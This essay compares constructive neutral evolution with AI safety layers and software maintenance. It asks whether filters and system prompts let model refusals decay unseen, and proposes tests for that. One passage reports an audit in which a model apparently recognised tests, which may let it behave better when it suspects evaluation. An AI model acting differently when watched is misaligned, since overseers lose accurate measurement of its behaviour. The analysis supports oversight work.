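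The standard account of CNE also relies heavily on counting. In the calculation with 20 masked sites, the protein ended up dependent on its partner because faulty sequences vastly outnumber the correct one. The protein fails when it loses that partner, whereas the five useless parts can all be removed at once without harm. Counting parts can't distinguish the two cases, and Walsh's simulation was built partly to do so.

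### Friendly fire in the Quandary Den

In the Quandary Den, a team of simulated characters fights opponents who stand at fixed positions on a grid. Each character follows a list of moves and attacks encoded in one gene, a string of 512 letters. Walsh first evolved a single character with the highest possible score. After that, each reproduction had a 1% chance of adding a gene and a separate 1% chance of removing one, so mutation alone was not biased towards growth or shrinkage. In one version of the experiment, any offspring that scored lower than its parent died, while in the other, all offspring survived.

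Walsh varied the type of attack, the starting positions, whether characters could hurt their teammates, and whether a new gene was random or a copy of an existing one. Walsh ran 64 trials of each of the 24 combinations. To see what a random walk would produce, Walsh also generated 65,536 random teams for each size and set of conditions and counted how many scored high enough.

The evolved teams had more genes than this count predicted in only two of the 24 combinations. In both, characters could hurt one another, all started from the same square, and each new gene began as a copy. Teams in many other combinations were smaller than predicted, but Walsh draws no strong conclusion from those because the teams might have grown with more time. Removing low-scoring offspring reduced the total number of genes more often than it increased it.

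The ratchet in the two positive cases comes from how a fight ends. When an extra character helps the team win sooner, the last instructions in every character's gene never run. Mutations in those instructions do no harm, and some of them create attacks on teammates. If the extra character disappears, the fight lasts longer and the hidden attacks take place, sometimes driving the score below zero. A shorter fight also leaves more instructions unused, so more attacks can accumulate. There is always a harmless way to add another character, since a new copy behaves just like a teammate whose actions are already safe.

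Walsh compares this to RNA editing, where the cell must correct something harmful before it takes effect. A milder dependence appeared under most conditions. Several characters came to share the attacks that one had previously made, so the team needed each of them, but only for a small contribution. Walsh found that a new random gene could generally replace any of these characters. The number of required parts can therefore grow even when the parts are loosely connected and replacements are easy to find.

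The positive result held when Walsh repeated the trials with 64 random arrangements of opponents. But each population had only one individual, so individuals never competed, and any mutation that passed the test took over at once. Walsh also had to restart some trials that got stuck because no offspring could maintain the score, so the most complicated teams may be under-represented.

### A ratchet driven by selection

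Useless complexity can also arise because of natural selection. In *Of Evolution, Systems and Complexity*, Beslon, Liard and colleagues (2021) used Aevol, a simulation in which digital organisms have genomes that encode simple mathematical shapes. An organism's fitness depends on how closely the sum of its shapes matches a target. The target in the simple environment was a triangle, which a single gene can match exactly, and the target in the complex environment was a bell curve, which no finite number of genes can.

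Each population had 1,024 individuals, began with one-gene organisms and evolved for 270,000 generations. Each environment had 300 runs, 100 at each of three mutation rates. Complex organisms evolved in 298 of the runs in the complex environment, but also in 229 of those in the simple environment, where complexity was a handicap. Fitness in the simple environment averaged 0.99 for simple organisms and 0.42 for complex ones, out of a maximum of 1.

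Of the 236 lineages that had become complex by generation 10,000, only nine had returned to simplicity 240,000 generations later. Beslon and colleagues attribute this persistence to sign epistasis, in which the same mutation can be helpful or harmful depending on the others already present. Some lineages began by refining their one gene. Others duplicated it and modified the copies, and from then on their best available improvements made them more complex. Their fitness kept rising, but going back to a single gene would have lowered it first. When the team switched off the large rearrangements that duplicate genes, 98% of runs produced simple organisms.

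Two further results rule out drift as the source of the organisms' extra genes, even though those genes gave no advantage over the simple design. Faster mutation limited complexity, when it should have sped up a neutral process, and complexity quickly collapsed when the team removed selection. These results weaken a common argument for CNE, that a complicated system arose neutrally if it is no better than a simple one. Selection can also drive a lineage to a needlessly complex design and keep it there.

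### Speijer's objection and the reply

Speijer, one of CNE's main critics, challenged the theory in 2011 in *Does constructive neutral evolution play an important role in the origin of cellular complexity?* One objection, as Catherall-Ostler and Dixit summarise it, is that CNE may be only a complicated way of saying that neutral mutations can drift through populations, which biologists already knew. If so, the theory makes no predictions of its own.

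Doolittle, Lukeš and colleagues (2011) replied the same year. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit draw on that reply to argue that the bias in the possible mutations gives CNE a direction. Drift alone has no direction, since it can make a system simpler as well as more complex. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit add that CNE was never meant to be a new force alongside mutation, migration, selection and drift. Like Muller's ratchet, which biologists still find worth naming, it results from familiar forces acting under particular conditions.

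This answers the charge of redundancy, and the later experiments strengthen the answer. For example, the hydrophobic ratchet predicts which parts of a protein's surface will become oily, which drift alone does not. But Speijer asked in his title whether the process is important, and a coherent mechanism can still be rare. The reply also doesn't rule out the other criticism, that apparently useless systems have benefits nobody has yet identified.

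### Lineages that lost parts

Many lineages have become simpler, so dependence can sometimes be undone. Beslon and colleagues give two examples, marine cyanobacteria and bacteria that live inside other organisms' cells. Another example is the spliceosome, which removes introns from genes in the cell nucleus. Vosseberg and Snel (2017), in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, estimate that it already contained about 80 proteins in the last common ancestor of all organisms with a cell nucleus. It later became more complicated in animals and plants, but smaller and simpler in organisms with streamlined genomes.

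Those organisms didn't have to repair every fault that the spliceosome masks, probably because it had fewer introns left to remove. The common ancestor had an estimated 4.3 introns for every thousand letters of coding sequence, nearly as many as a typical animal or plant, whereas most single-celled relatives have far fewer. Losing an intron removes both a fault and the need to mask it, so a lineage that has lost most of its introns can probably do without some of the machinery. The calculation with 20 masked sites leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the cell still needs the faulty protein.

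The timing doesn't fit a steady ratchet either. Vosseberg and Snel conclude that the spliceosome grew in rapid bursts, followed by stagnation or simplification. Much of the growth came from duplication. Seven different proteins now form a ring around one of the spliceosome's small RNAs, and they probably descend from a ring of seven identical ones. The fungal pump's ring became more varied in a similar way. Vosseberg and Snel think that selection and neutral evolution both contributed, but that neutral evolution was mainly responsible for turning self-splicing introns into such elaborate machinery.

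### How much of life's complexity does CNE explain?

Catherall-Ostler and Dixit list 20 cellular traits that biologists have suggested CNE might explain, from the ribosome, which makes proteins, to the internal clock of mammalian cells. For most of these traits, the evidence consists of plausibility arguments and comparisons between living species. Only a handful of studies have reconstructed an ancestor, which requires enough surviving relatives to infer its sequence and a way to test whether the result works.

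The experiments show that dependence can arise without a detectable gain in function. In the fungal pump, one mutation in each copy was enough to reproduce most of the dependence, and in Fcy1 hundreds of pairs of faults would be enough to produce it. None of this work followed a natural population from a harmless addition, through the spread of a masked fault, to a part it could not lose. Finnigan and colleagues wrote that they did not know how widely their findings applied, though many other molecular machines also consist of related proteins that could have diverged in the same way. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of life's complexity arose this way, and the answer may differ between steps in the evolution of a single protein, as it seems to have done in haemoglobin.

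## Does the mechanism carry over to AI systems?

In the laboratory, a protein can come to depend on a partner without any benefit to the cell. The corresponding argument about AI systems has four premises:

1. A safety layer masks faults in the parts beneath it.
2. Developers test the system with the layer on.
3. Faults therefore accumulate beneath the layer without anyone noticing.
4. Removing the layer exposes all of them at once.

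All four would hold for an output filter that hid a model's weakening refusals until the developer could no longer remove the filter safely. But any of the four could be false for a real system.

### Does the layer mask faults?

A filter masks a fault only if it catches the cases where the model fails. If the model mishandles requests in Hindi and the filter works only in English, the fault stays visible. A filter that blocks only what the model would have refused anyway masks no fault now, but it could mask one later if the model stopped refusing some of those requests.

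Developers can check for masking by planting a fault, such as training a copy of the model to refuse less often. They can then measure how far the system's score falls with the safety layer on and with it off. If the layer masks the fault, the score should fall much less with the layer on. If it falls equally in both cases, the premise is false for that fault.

A system prompt can mask much of a model's tendency to help with harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports pre-release tests of the model, including single harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of the model's responses helped with the requested harm. With the prompt that Anthropic uses on its consumer site, claude.ai, 0.47% did.

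A safety layer can also hide a model's abilities. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 performed much like the older Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, because Fable 5's classifiers detected cybersecurity requests and passed them to Opus 4.8.

In CNE, whatever masks a fault has to be present before the fault appears. Developers often add a safety layer because they have already found a problem, in which case the system needed the layer from the start. But the layer may cover more than the problem that prompted it. For example, an instruction to be careful with medical questions could later hide a new weakness in how the model discusses drugs.

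### Do developers test with the layer on?

Anthropic's harmful-request tests contradict this premise. The company ran them without the real-time detectors and offline monitoring it uses in production, and reported the results with and without the system prompt, so it can see if the model's own refusals weaken.

Outside testers have had less freedom. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when they tried to measure Fable 5 with its classifiers running, flagged prompts never reached the model. Testers who used the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who didn't search that log could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

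Turning off every external layer may still not reveal how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. Investigators examined the model's internal computations for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice. They found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a decline in their ordinary behaviour could go unnoticed even with the external layers off.

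We would need a particular developer's release records to tell whether the premise holds for it. The premise holds if the developer approved each version based only on whole-system scores. It fails if the developer also checked the parts beneath the layer and could act on the results.

### Mutation, selection and drift in an AI stack

Faults accumulate only if something produces them and something lets them persist. In AI systems, the counterpart of mutation is any change beneath the safety layer, such as further fine-tuning, a new base model or an edited prompt. These changes can damage behaviour that nobody meant to touch. But developers make them for a purpose, whereas mutations occur whether or not they are useful. A new base model can also alter thousands of behaviours at once.

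A ratchet works only if changes damage the masked behaviour more often than they repair it. Stoltzfus could estimate this bias for RNA editing by counting the possible insertions and deletions. The possible changes from fine-tuning are not as easy to count. Training a model for an unrelated task may well weaken its refusals more often than it strengthens them, but developers also train models specifically to refuse. The net effect on refusals depends on how much of each kind of training they do.

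Release testing works like purifying selection because a developer can reject or repair a version that fails. Complaints and incidents add to this selection after release. Selection acts only on faults that affect the results, so a fault that a filter always catches can persist, much as a masked mutation does.

Genetic drift has no close counterpart in AI development, because developers usually replace one version with another on purpose. But a ratchet can also arise in a population of one, as it does in Walsh's simulation. That case is more like a software release than like a gene spreading through a species.

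Small declines can also get through because tests are imprecise. The margin of error on Fable 5.1's score without a system prompt was 0.73 percentage points. This test could not reliably detect a change that made the model a tenth of a point worse, so the developer would keep or discard the change for other reasons. Such a change is the nearest equivalent to a mutation too mild for selection to act on.

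Larger declines can accompany improvements because a model's abilities and faults share one set of weights, much as a harmful mutation can spread with a beneficial one near it. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 outperformed Fable 5 on most capability tests and matched or beat it on coding tasks at roughly half the cost per task. But it was worse than Fable 5 at handling single harmful requests without a system prompt. The company couldn't release the improvements without this weakness unless it changed the model again.

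To find out whether faults are accumulating, a developer could run the same test on every version with the safety layer turned off. If the premise is right, that score should keep falling while the complete system's score stays level. If the score without the layer holds steady or improves, the premise is wrong, at least for the faults the test covers. A falling score would not prove that the layer caused the decline. A better test of that would compare two product lines, one with the layer and one without, to see whether the model declined more in the line with the layer.

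Anthropic's published scores show no steady decline. In July 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 in its tests of harmful requests and related behaviour. In the September tests without a system prompt, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all had failure rates of about 3–4%, while Fable 5.1 had a rate of 5.33%.

### The paradox of robustness

Faults can also accumulate because preventing them is no longer worth the resources it takes. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, calls the general pattern the paradox of robustness. The better a system protects itself against the failure of its components, the more those components tend to decay.

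Frank's biological example is cancer. The body has several defences, including brakes on cell division and a programme that makes damaged cells kill themselves. Suppose evolution adds another. The body is safer at first, but losing one of the old defences now does less harm, so selection maintains the old defences less strongly. Mutations that weaken an old defence can spread, or it can evolve into a version that uses fewer resources but is less reliable. After that, removing the new defence would leave the body with only the weakened old ones.

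In *Maladaptation and the paradox of robustness in evolution* (2007), Frank had already described how this process could repeat. Decay of the old parts makes further protection useful, which allows more decay, and the layers of protection accumulate. Frank also asked how important the process had been in the history of life. In 2023, Frank still found the logic compelling but good biological examples hard to find, because a biologist would have to establish when the new protection arose and then trace the decline of the older parts.

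The best example Frank could find came from computer storage. Hard drives used to be expensive, partly because manufacturers had to make each one very reliable. Engineers then developed RAID (redundant arrays of inexpensive disks). The simplest version keeps a full copy of the data on each of two disks, but this doubles the number of disks and slows the system. Many arrays instead use a controller, a small computer that breaks the data into chunks and spreads them across several disks with enough duplication to survive a disk failure. An operator can replace a failed disk while the system is running, and the controller rebuilds its contents from the others.

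With this protection, designers switched to cheaper disks that failed more often. Suppose the chance of losing data in a given period must not exceed 0.1%. A single disk has to meet that standard by itself. If two disks hold full copies and fail independently, each can have about a 3.2% chance of failing, because the chance that both fail is 3.2% of 3.2%, or roughly 0.1%. Removing one of those two disks would then make data loss about 32 times as likely.

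The result resembles CNE, but the cause is different. The disks "did not drift neutrally", as Frank puts it. Designers knew the cheaper disks were worse and chose them because the whole system was better value. In CNE, the masked part decays because nothing prevents it, even if its decay saves nothing. The protective layer also improved reliability from the start, whereas CNE can begin with an addition that has no benefit.

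AI developers resemble the disk designers in some respects. They usually add a safety layer for a reason, and making the model beneath it reliable requires training and testing and leads to some wrongly refused requests. A company with a good output filter could reasonably decide to spend less on refusal training. That decision would leave evidence, such as a smaller budget or a lower reliability target for the model alone. If the model's reliability declined by accident, we would expect no such decision, and the decline could occur even where it saved no money.

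The figures for Fable 5.1 don't clearly fit either account. If Anthropic had accepted weaker refusals in exchange for a more helpful model, we might expect Fable 5.1 to refuse fewer harmless requests than Fable 5. But Fable 5 already refused only 0.01% of the harmless requests in the test without a system prompt, so Fable 5.1 had almost no room to improve. Anthropic might have saved effort elsewhere, but the published results don't show that it did.

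Besides letting a model decay, a protective layer can let a developer offer a more dangerous one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can make Fable available to everyone because of its biology and cybersecurity safeguards. As models become more capable of harm, removing such a layer may become riskier with each generation, even if the models' refusals stay just as reliable.

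Another difference, according to Frank, is that engineers can discard a design and start over, while evolution has to work with what already exists. But he suspects that human institutions more often change step by step than start over, so they too may accumulate layers that they can't easily remove.

### How much can a filter hide?

Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on the decay that a filter can hide. Let f be the share of requests on which the model fails and c the share of those failures that the filter catches. The complete system then fails at a rate of f(1 − c). If the target is r, the system passes as long as

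f ≤ r/(1 − c).

Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 requests, so r = 0.1%, and the filter catches 95% of failures. The model can then fail on up to 2% of requests. At that rate, a million requests would produce 20,000 failures. The filter would catch 19,000 and let 1,000 through. Removing the filter would multiply the failures that reach users by 20.

If the model failed on only 0.1% of requests when the developer added the filter, it could have met the target alone, and the filter would have cut the rate to 0.005%. Once the model's own failure rate rose above 0.1%, the system would need the filter to meet the target, but it would not miss the target until that rate passed 2%. Between those two rates, a team that checked only whether the system met its target would see no reason to worry.

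Better filters leave more room for decay:

| Share of failures the filter catches | Highest failure rate the model can have | Increase in failures if the filter is removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 times |
| 80% | 0.5% | 5 times |
| 95% | 2% | 20 times |
| 99% | 10% | 100 times |

These are limits rather than forecasts, since a developer who keeps the model's own failure rate at 0.1% can remove even the best filter and still meet the target.

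The calculation also assumes that the filter's catch rate, c, stays constant. A filter trained on today's failures may miss new kinds, and attackers look for requests that it misses. If the model fails on 2% of requests and c drops from 95% to 90%, the complete system fails at twice the permitted rate. Because the filter masks failures imperfectly, part of the decay shows up in ordinary tests, which gives some warning. A second filter would leave room for still more decay, but only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

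Anthropic's September figures allow a similar calculation for the system prompt. A prompt changes what the model writes instead of catching failures afterwards, so here c is the share of failures that disappear when the prompt is present.

| Model | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt | Share that disappears | Increase if the prompt is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% | 4.2 times |
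| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% | 6.7 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% | 11.3 times |

Results with the prompt barely changed from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but results without it got much worse. Someone who looked only at claude.ai would have missed the decline. Whether the prompt became load-bearing depends on the failure rate the developer would tolerate. If the limit were 4% of these requests, Fable 5 would pass without the prompt and Fable 5.1 would not, as the two-date test requires. If the limit were 1%, both models would need the prompt.

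But this is one comparison between two models, and the decline may be less serious than it looks. Anthropic graded the answers strictly. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. In longer conversations without the prompt, the model did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, though it did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The prompts may also have differed between the two releases.

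The last premise, that removal exposes every hidden fault at once, is true only if nothing else catches them. Even without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 normally has classifiers and monitoring around it. A developer can also withdraw a layer in stages. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026, it kept barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The two-date test can check this premise. If the premise is right, removing the layer should lower the score more a year after its introduction than at the start.

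### AI safety debt

Software engineers use the term technical debt for the later cost of shortcuts in building a program. Wallich and Douglas (2026) extend the idea to AI in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, defining safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the approach it needs. In their view, this debt is growing quickly because developers in a hurry choose protections that won't work for more capable and less transparent models.

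Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. A model's abilities and uses change unpredictably. Closing a safety gap may require solving an open scientific problem, whereas a programmer usually knows how to tidy up bad code. The harm falls largely on third parties, which weakens the developer's incentive to fix the problem. (A harmful mutation, by contrast, harms the organism that carries it.) And attackers, or the AI systems themselves, may exploit the gaps.

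They also argue that the filters developers add with each new tool become necessary. Suppose an assistant can only read email, and its developer adds a filter against messages containing hidden instructions. At first, a successful attack might produce a misleading summary. If the developer later lets the assistant make payments, the same attack could cost the user money. The filter then matters much more, even though the model has not become any worse at recognising such messages. This fits the case in which a part becomes necessary because someone has built other things on it. CNE would instead require the model's own resistance to weaken while the filter protects it.

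Wallich and Douglas support their claim with a constructed example, not with measurements from a deployed system. To test the claim, a developer would have to measure the harm from switching off the filter before and after adding each tool. If the harm stayed below the acceptable limit after every addition, the filter would not have become load-bearing.

The proposed remedy is a register of "debt cards", each linking a safety claim to its evidence and to the organisation's decisions. The register is meant to collect gaps from across the organisation and prompt people to consider in advance how the evidence may go out of date. A hypothetical card for Fable 5.1's system prompt might record the claim that claude.ai rarely helps with harmful requests, the 0.47% failure rate as evidence, and a decision to rely on the prompt for now. If it also recorded the 5.33% rate without the prompt, anyone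 who wanted to shorten the prompt would know how much the low failure rate depended on it.

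## Does ordinary software accumulate parts that cannot be removed?

Conventional software is a useful comparison because, like an AI stack, it changes in small steps and its developers can redesign it. Programmers were adding parts to working software long before language models had filters, and much of that history is in public archives, where researchers can check what happened.

### Lehman's law

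The computer scientist Manny Lehman proposed several laws of software evolution. According to his law of increasing complexity, quoted in *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016), a program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to keep it simple. The law is hard to refute because, if a program gets simpler, a defender can reply that somebody must have done that work.

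To test the law, researchers need a measure of complexity. A common one, cyclomatic complexity, counts the places where a program can go one way or another. *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* (Israeli and Feitelson) tracked this and other measures across 810 versions of the core of the Linux operating system, released over 14 years. The system kept growing, but the average complexity of its functions (the units into which programmers divide code) fell, mainly because developers added many small ones.

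The average number of decision points per function can fall while the total rises. If ten functions have ten decision points each, and developers add ten more functions with two each, the total goes from 100 to 120 but the average drops from 10 to 6. Whether the program became more complex depends on which figure matters to the person maintaining it.

Results for other programs vary too. Mens cites a study of 108 open-source projects in which only 38 belonged to a group with rising complexity. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reviews earlier studies and concludes that Lehman's law of increasing complexity and two of his other laws hold for most open-source projects, but not all.

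All these measures count the parts a system has, not the parts it needs, so even a steady rise in complexity would be weak evidence for CNE.

### Correction cascades and other tangles

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) shows dependence more clearly. In it, Google engineers describe problems they had maintaining systems that learn from data, and argue that such systems accumulate technical debt faster than ordinary programs.

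One obstacle to removing parts is entanglement. Training sets the weight a model gives each input signal in light of the others, so changing one signal can change the importance of all the rest. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that replaces its product numbers. To ease the transition, engineers let a model use both the old and new numbers. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them.

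In this example, the result of an ablation depends on whether the rest of the system can adjust. The existing model relied on the old numbers, even though the company had no lasting need for them. If the engineers had retrained the model without them, it might have done just as well.

A correction cascade begins when a team needs a model for a problem slightly different from one that an existing model solves. Instead of training a model from scratch, the team trains a small one to correct the existing model's output. Suppose a delivery company has a model that predicts how long a trip takes by car, and it predicts 30 minutes for a trip that takes 34. A second team needs times for bicycles. The same trip takes 40 minutes by bicycle, so the team's model learns to add 10 minutes to the car prediction. A third team needs times for bicycles at night, when the trip takes 45 minutes, so its model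 adds 5 minutes to the bicycle prediction.

The first team now fixes the car model:

| Trip | True time | Prediction before the fix | Prediction after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 34 minutes | 30 | 34 |
| Bicycle | 40 minutes | 30 + 10 = 40 | 34 + 10 = 44 |
| Bicycle at night | 45 minutes | 40 + 5 = 45 | 44 + 5 = 49 |

If the three kinds of trip are equally common, the average error doubles from 1.3 to 2.7 minutes. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", because making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. The company can fix this by retraining the bicycle model to add 6 minutes instead of 10, which also corrects the night predictions. It could also train a single model that takes the kind of trip as an input.

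Other models were built around the car model's error and came to depend on it, which is the third of the four reasons why a part stays. A cascade could also hide a model's decline. If the car model got worse and predicted only 20 minutes, the bicycle team could retrain its own model to add 20, and bicycle customers wouldn't notice. The bicycle service would then depend on a correction twice as large as before. This would be much closer to CNE, but Sculley and colleagues don't report how often either kind of cascade occurs.

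The fix is harder when the first team doesn't know about the others. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge, perhaps by reading it from a log. The owner can't warn the teams running those systems about a change or test the change against them. Restricting access prevents this, but without restrictions, engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is most convenient.

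### Hyrum's law

Software that doesn't learn also accumulates parts that cannot be removed. The book *Software Engineering at Google* describes Hyrum's law: once a system has enough users, every behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the developers promised.

Their example is a hash table, a common way to store items in no guaranteed order. In practice the items may come out in the same order every time, and some programmers write code that works only if they do. Changing the order, for example to make the table faster, then breaks that code. Some programming languages shuffle the order deliberately so that nobody can rely on it. But some programs use the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers, and these would break if it stopped.

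This is a closer match to CNE than a correction cascade is. The stable order served no purpose when it first appeared, but it was already there to mask the mistake when a programmer forgot to sort the items, as presuppression requires. More of these mistakes can accumulate as more people write code, and nothing prompts anyone to correct code that works. Unlike in CNE, a programmer who finds the mistake can usually fix it by adding an instruction to sort the items.

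### Eleven lines of JavaScript

Many programs download small pieces of shared code, called packages, instead of including their own. These packages depend on other packages in turn. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) measured complexity as the number of dependencies per package and found partial support for Lehman's law in these networks.

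One such package, left-pad, added characters to the start of a piece of text until it reached a given length. It contained 11 lines of JavaScript, according to *How one developer just broke Node, Babel and thousands of projects*. On 22 March 2016 its author, Azer Koçulu, withdrew it and 272 other packages after a dispute over the name of one of them. npm, the company that ran the package registry, soon observed hundreds of failures a minute. The withdrawal affected thousands of projects, many of which used left-pad only through another package.

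Another programmer, Cameron Westland, published an identical replacement within ten minutes. Many projects still failed, because a package in their chain of dependencies required version 0.0.3 and the replacement was version 1.0.0. npm ended the disruption after two and a half hours by restoring the original from a backup.

Left-pad passes the two-date test. Removing it on the day of its release would have harmed nobody, but its later removal broke thousands of projects. Those projects had been built on the package, whereas the masked protein in CNE loses an ability it once had. The code was trivial to replace, but the projects needed a package with a particular name and version number. npm's response protected users but made packages that others use harder to withdraw.

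### Knight Capital

Leaving an unused part in place can be worse than removing it. On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

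Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but this was harmless as long as nobody ran it.

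In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When orders with that setting reached that server, they started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market with nothing to stop it. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. On the morning of these trades, its systems had sent staff 97 automated emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

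Knight then uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so it started there too.

Knight's system did not need Power Peg, and the company had intended to delete it. Power Peg's decay resembles the hidden attacks in Walsh's simulation, which could accumulate because the instructions never ran. The seven servers did come to depend on the new code, since removing it exposed the old fault. But that fault was seven years older than the code that masked it, whereas in CNE the masking comes before the fault. The way the system was used had also changed, because customers had only just begun to send orders with the reused setting.

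### Deleting code at scale

Some companies now delete old code automatically. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes a system called SCARF that maps which pieces of code refer to which others, then adds records of what actually runs, such as whether anyone still visits a web address. It proposes deleting code that nothing in use can reach. Engineers review most proposals, but for some programming languages Meta trusts the analysis enough to skip the review.

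In five years, Meta's SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code through over 370,000 proposals, an average of about 270 lines each. *Automating product deprecation* (Meta, 2023) reports that SCARF also removed petabytes of unused data in a single year. A similar project at Google, Sensenmann, makes more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code (Norman, 2023). Engineers also simplify code by hand. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) found that over 14% of code changes at Meta were explicitly meant to improve existing code.

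An early version of SCARF examined one piece of code at a time and deleted it only if nothing referred to it. It missed obsolete pieces that referred to each other, because each appeared to be in use. When Meta began to analyse the whole map of references at once, it removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of its largest collections. So removing parts one at a time can overcount the parts a system needs when obsolete parts depend on each other, and can undercount them when two filters do the same job.

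The system sometimes deletes code that is still needed, and some of these deletions have reached the public service. Programs can refer to code in ways that are hard to detect, for example by assembling its name while they run. Meta therefore also searches for the name as plain text and keeps the code if in doubt, which leaves some dead code in place. Keeping dead code is also risky. Uber's *Introducing Piranha*, about a tool for deleting code left behind by old feature switches, warns that such code may unexpectedly become active again, as it did at Knight.

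These figures are good evidence that engineers can remove parts of large systems. But dead code is the easiest case, since by definition nothing in use depends on it. It is also unclear how many other companies do this. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) reports little earlier research on deleting code at an industrial scale.

Removing a system takes longer if people still use it. Google's engineers often begin by switching it off for short periods, then for longer ones. This is a form of ablation, and it reveals unknown dependencies while the system can still be switched back on. Google found that removal projects rarely make progress unless a particular team is responsible for them, partly because the drawbacks of leaving an old system running are hard to see. Engineers sometimes resist removing old code because they like it. If a company runs the old system and its replacement side by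 side for too long, the two may come to depend on each other, which makes both hard to remove.

### Safety clutter

Safety procedures can also outlast their usefulness. In 2018 Drew Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that organisations adopt in the name of safety but that do not make work safer. Lingard reports in *What is safety clutter, really?* that construction companies are reluctant to remove such practices even though they worry about having too many.

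Clutter builds up in several ways. Two departments may ask for the same information on different forms. A rule that makes sense for one dangerous task may spread to harmless ones, so that a worker on a stepladder needs the same permit as one on a roof. A procedure may also specify more detail than the job requires.

Safety clutter persists mainly because adding a procedure is easier than removing one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes research in which none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. Managers feel constant pressure to improve safety, and a new procedure is a visible response. Even attempts to simplify can backfire if they replace several specific rules with a general one that applies to everybody.

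It can also be hard to get evidence that a procedure is useless. Suppose a site has a serious accident once every ten years on average, and dropping a procedure would double that rate. The chance of a year without an accident would still be about 82%, compared with 90% if the procedure made no difference. A manager who dropped it and saw no accident for a year would learn very little. WorkSafe Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it* recommends the more direct approach of finding out how people actually do the work and what keeps them safe.

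Clutter accumulates without being removed, but nothing comes to depend on it. A procedure that contributes nothing to safety can be removed without harm, however long it has been there. It stays because nobody knows whether it is needed, which may also be true of some AI filters.

### Does AI-written code add to the problem?

AI tools now write much of the code that people will later have to maintain. GitHub, the main public host for code, counted more than 1.1 million public projects that adopted such tools between 2024 and 2025, according to *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026).

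*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of Cursor, an AI coding assistant that can edit many files at once. The researchers used Cursor's configuration files to identify 806 open-source projects that had adopted it, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared changes in these projects with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects without such files.

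Relative to the comparison group, code complexity (an estimate of how hard the code is to understand) rose by 41.6% in the adopting projects, and automatic warnings about possible defects rose by 30.3%. Developers produced far more code at first, but this increase in speed disappeared after two months, while the extra complexity remained.

Much of the increase came from having more code. Once He and colleagues controlled for project size, the increase in warnings was no longer significant and complexity was only about 9% higher, which is the better estimate of how much more complicated Cursor made code of a given size. Higher complexity slowed later work, but not enough to explain why the whole gain in speed vanished. He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated and used the tool less. The results come from volunteer projects and from tools that are now well out of date.

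Individual changes add complexity far more often than they remove it. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects and that people had accepted or rejected without discussion. Of these changes, 36.88% increased cyclomatic complexity, 3.23% reduced it, and the rest left it unchanged. Overall, a change's effect on complexity made no difference to whether the project accepted it.

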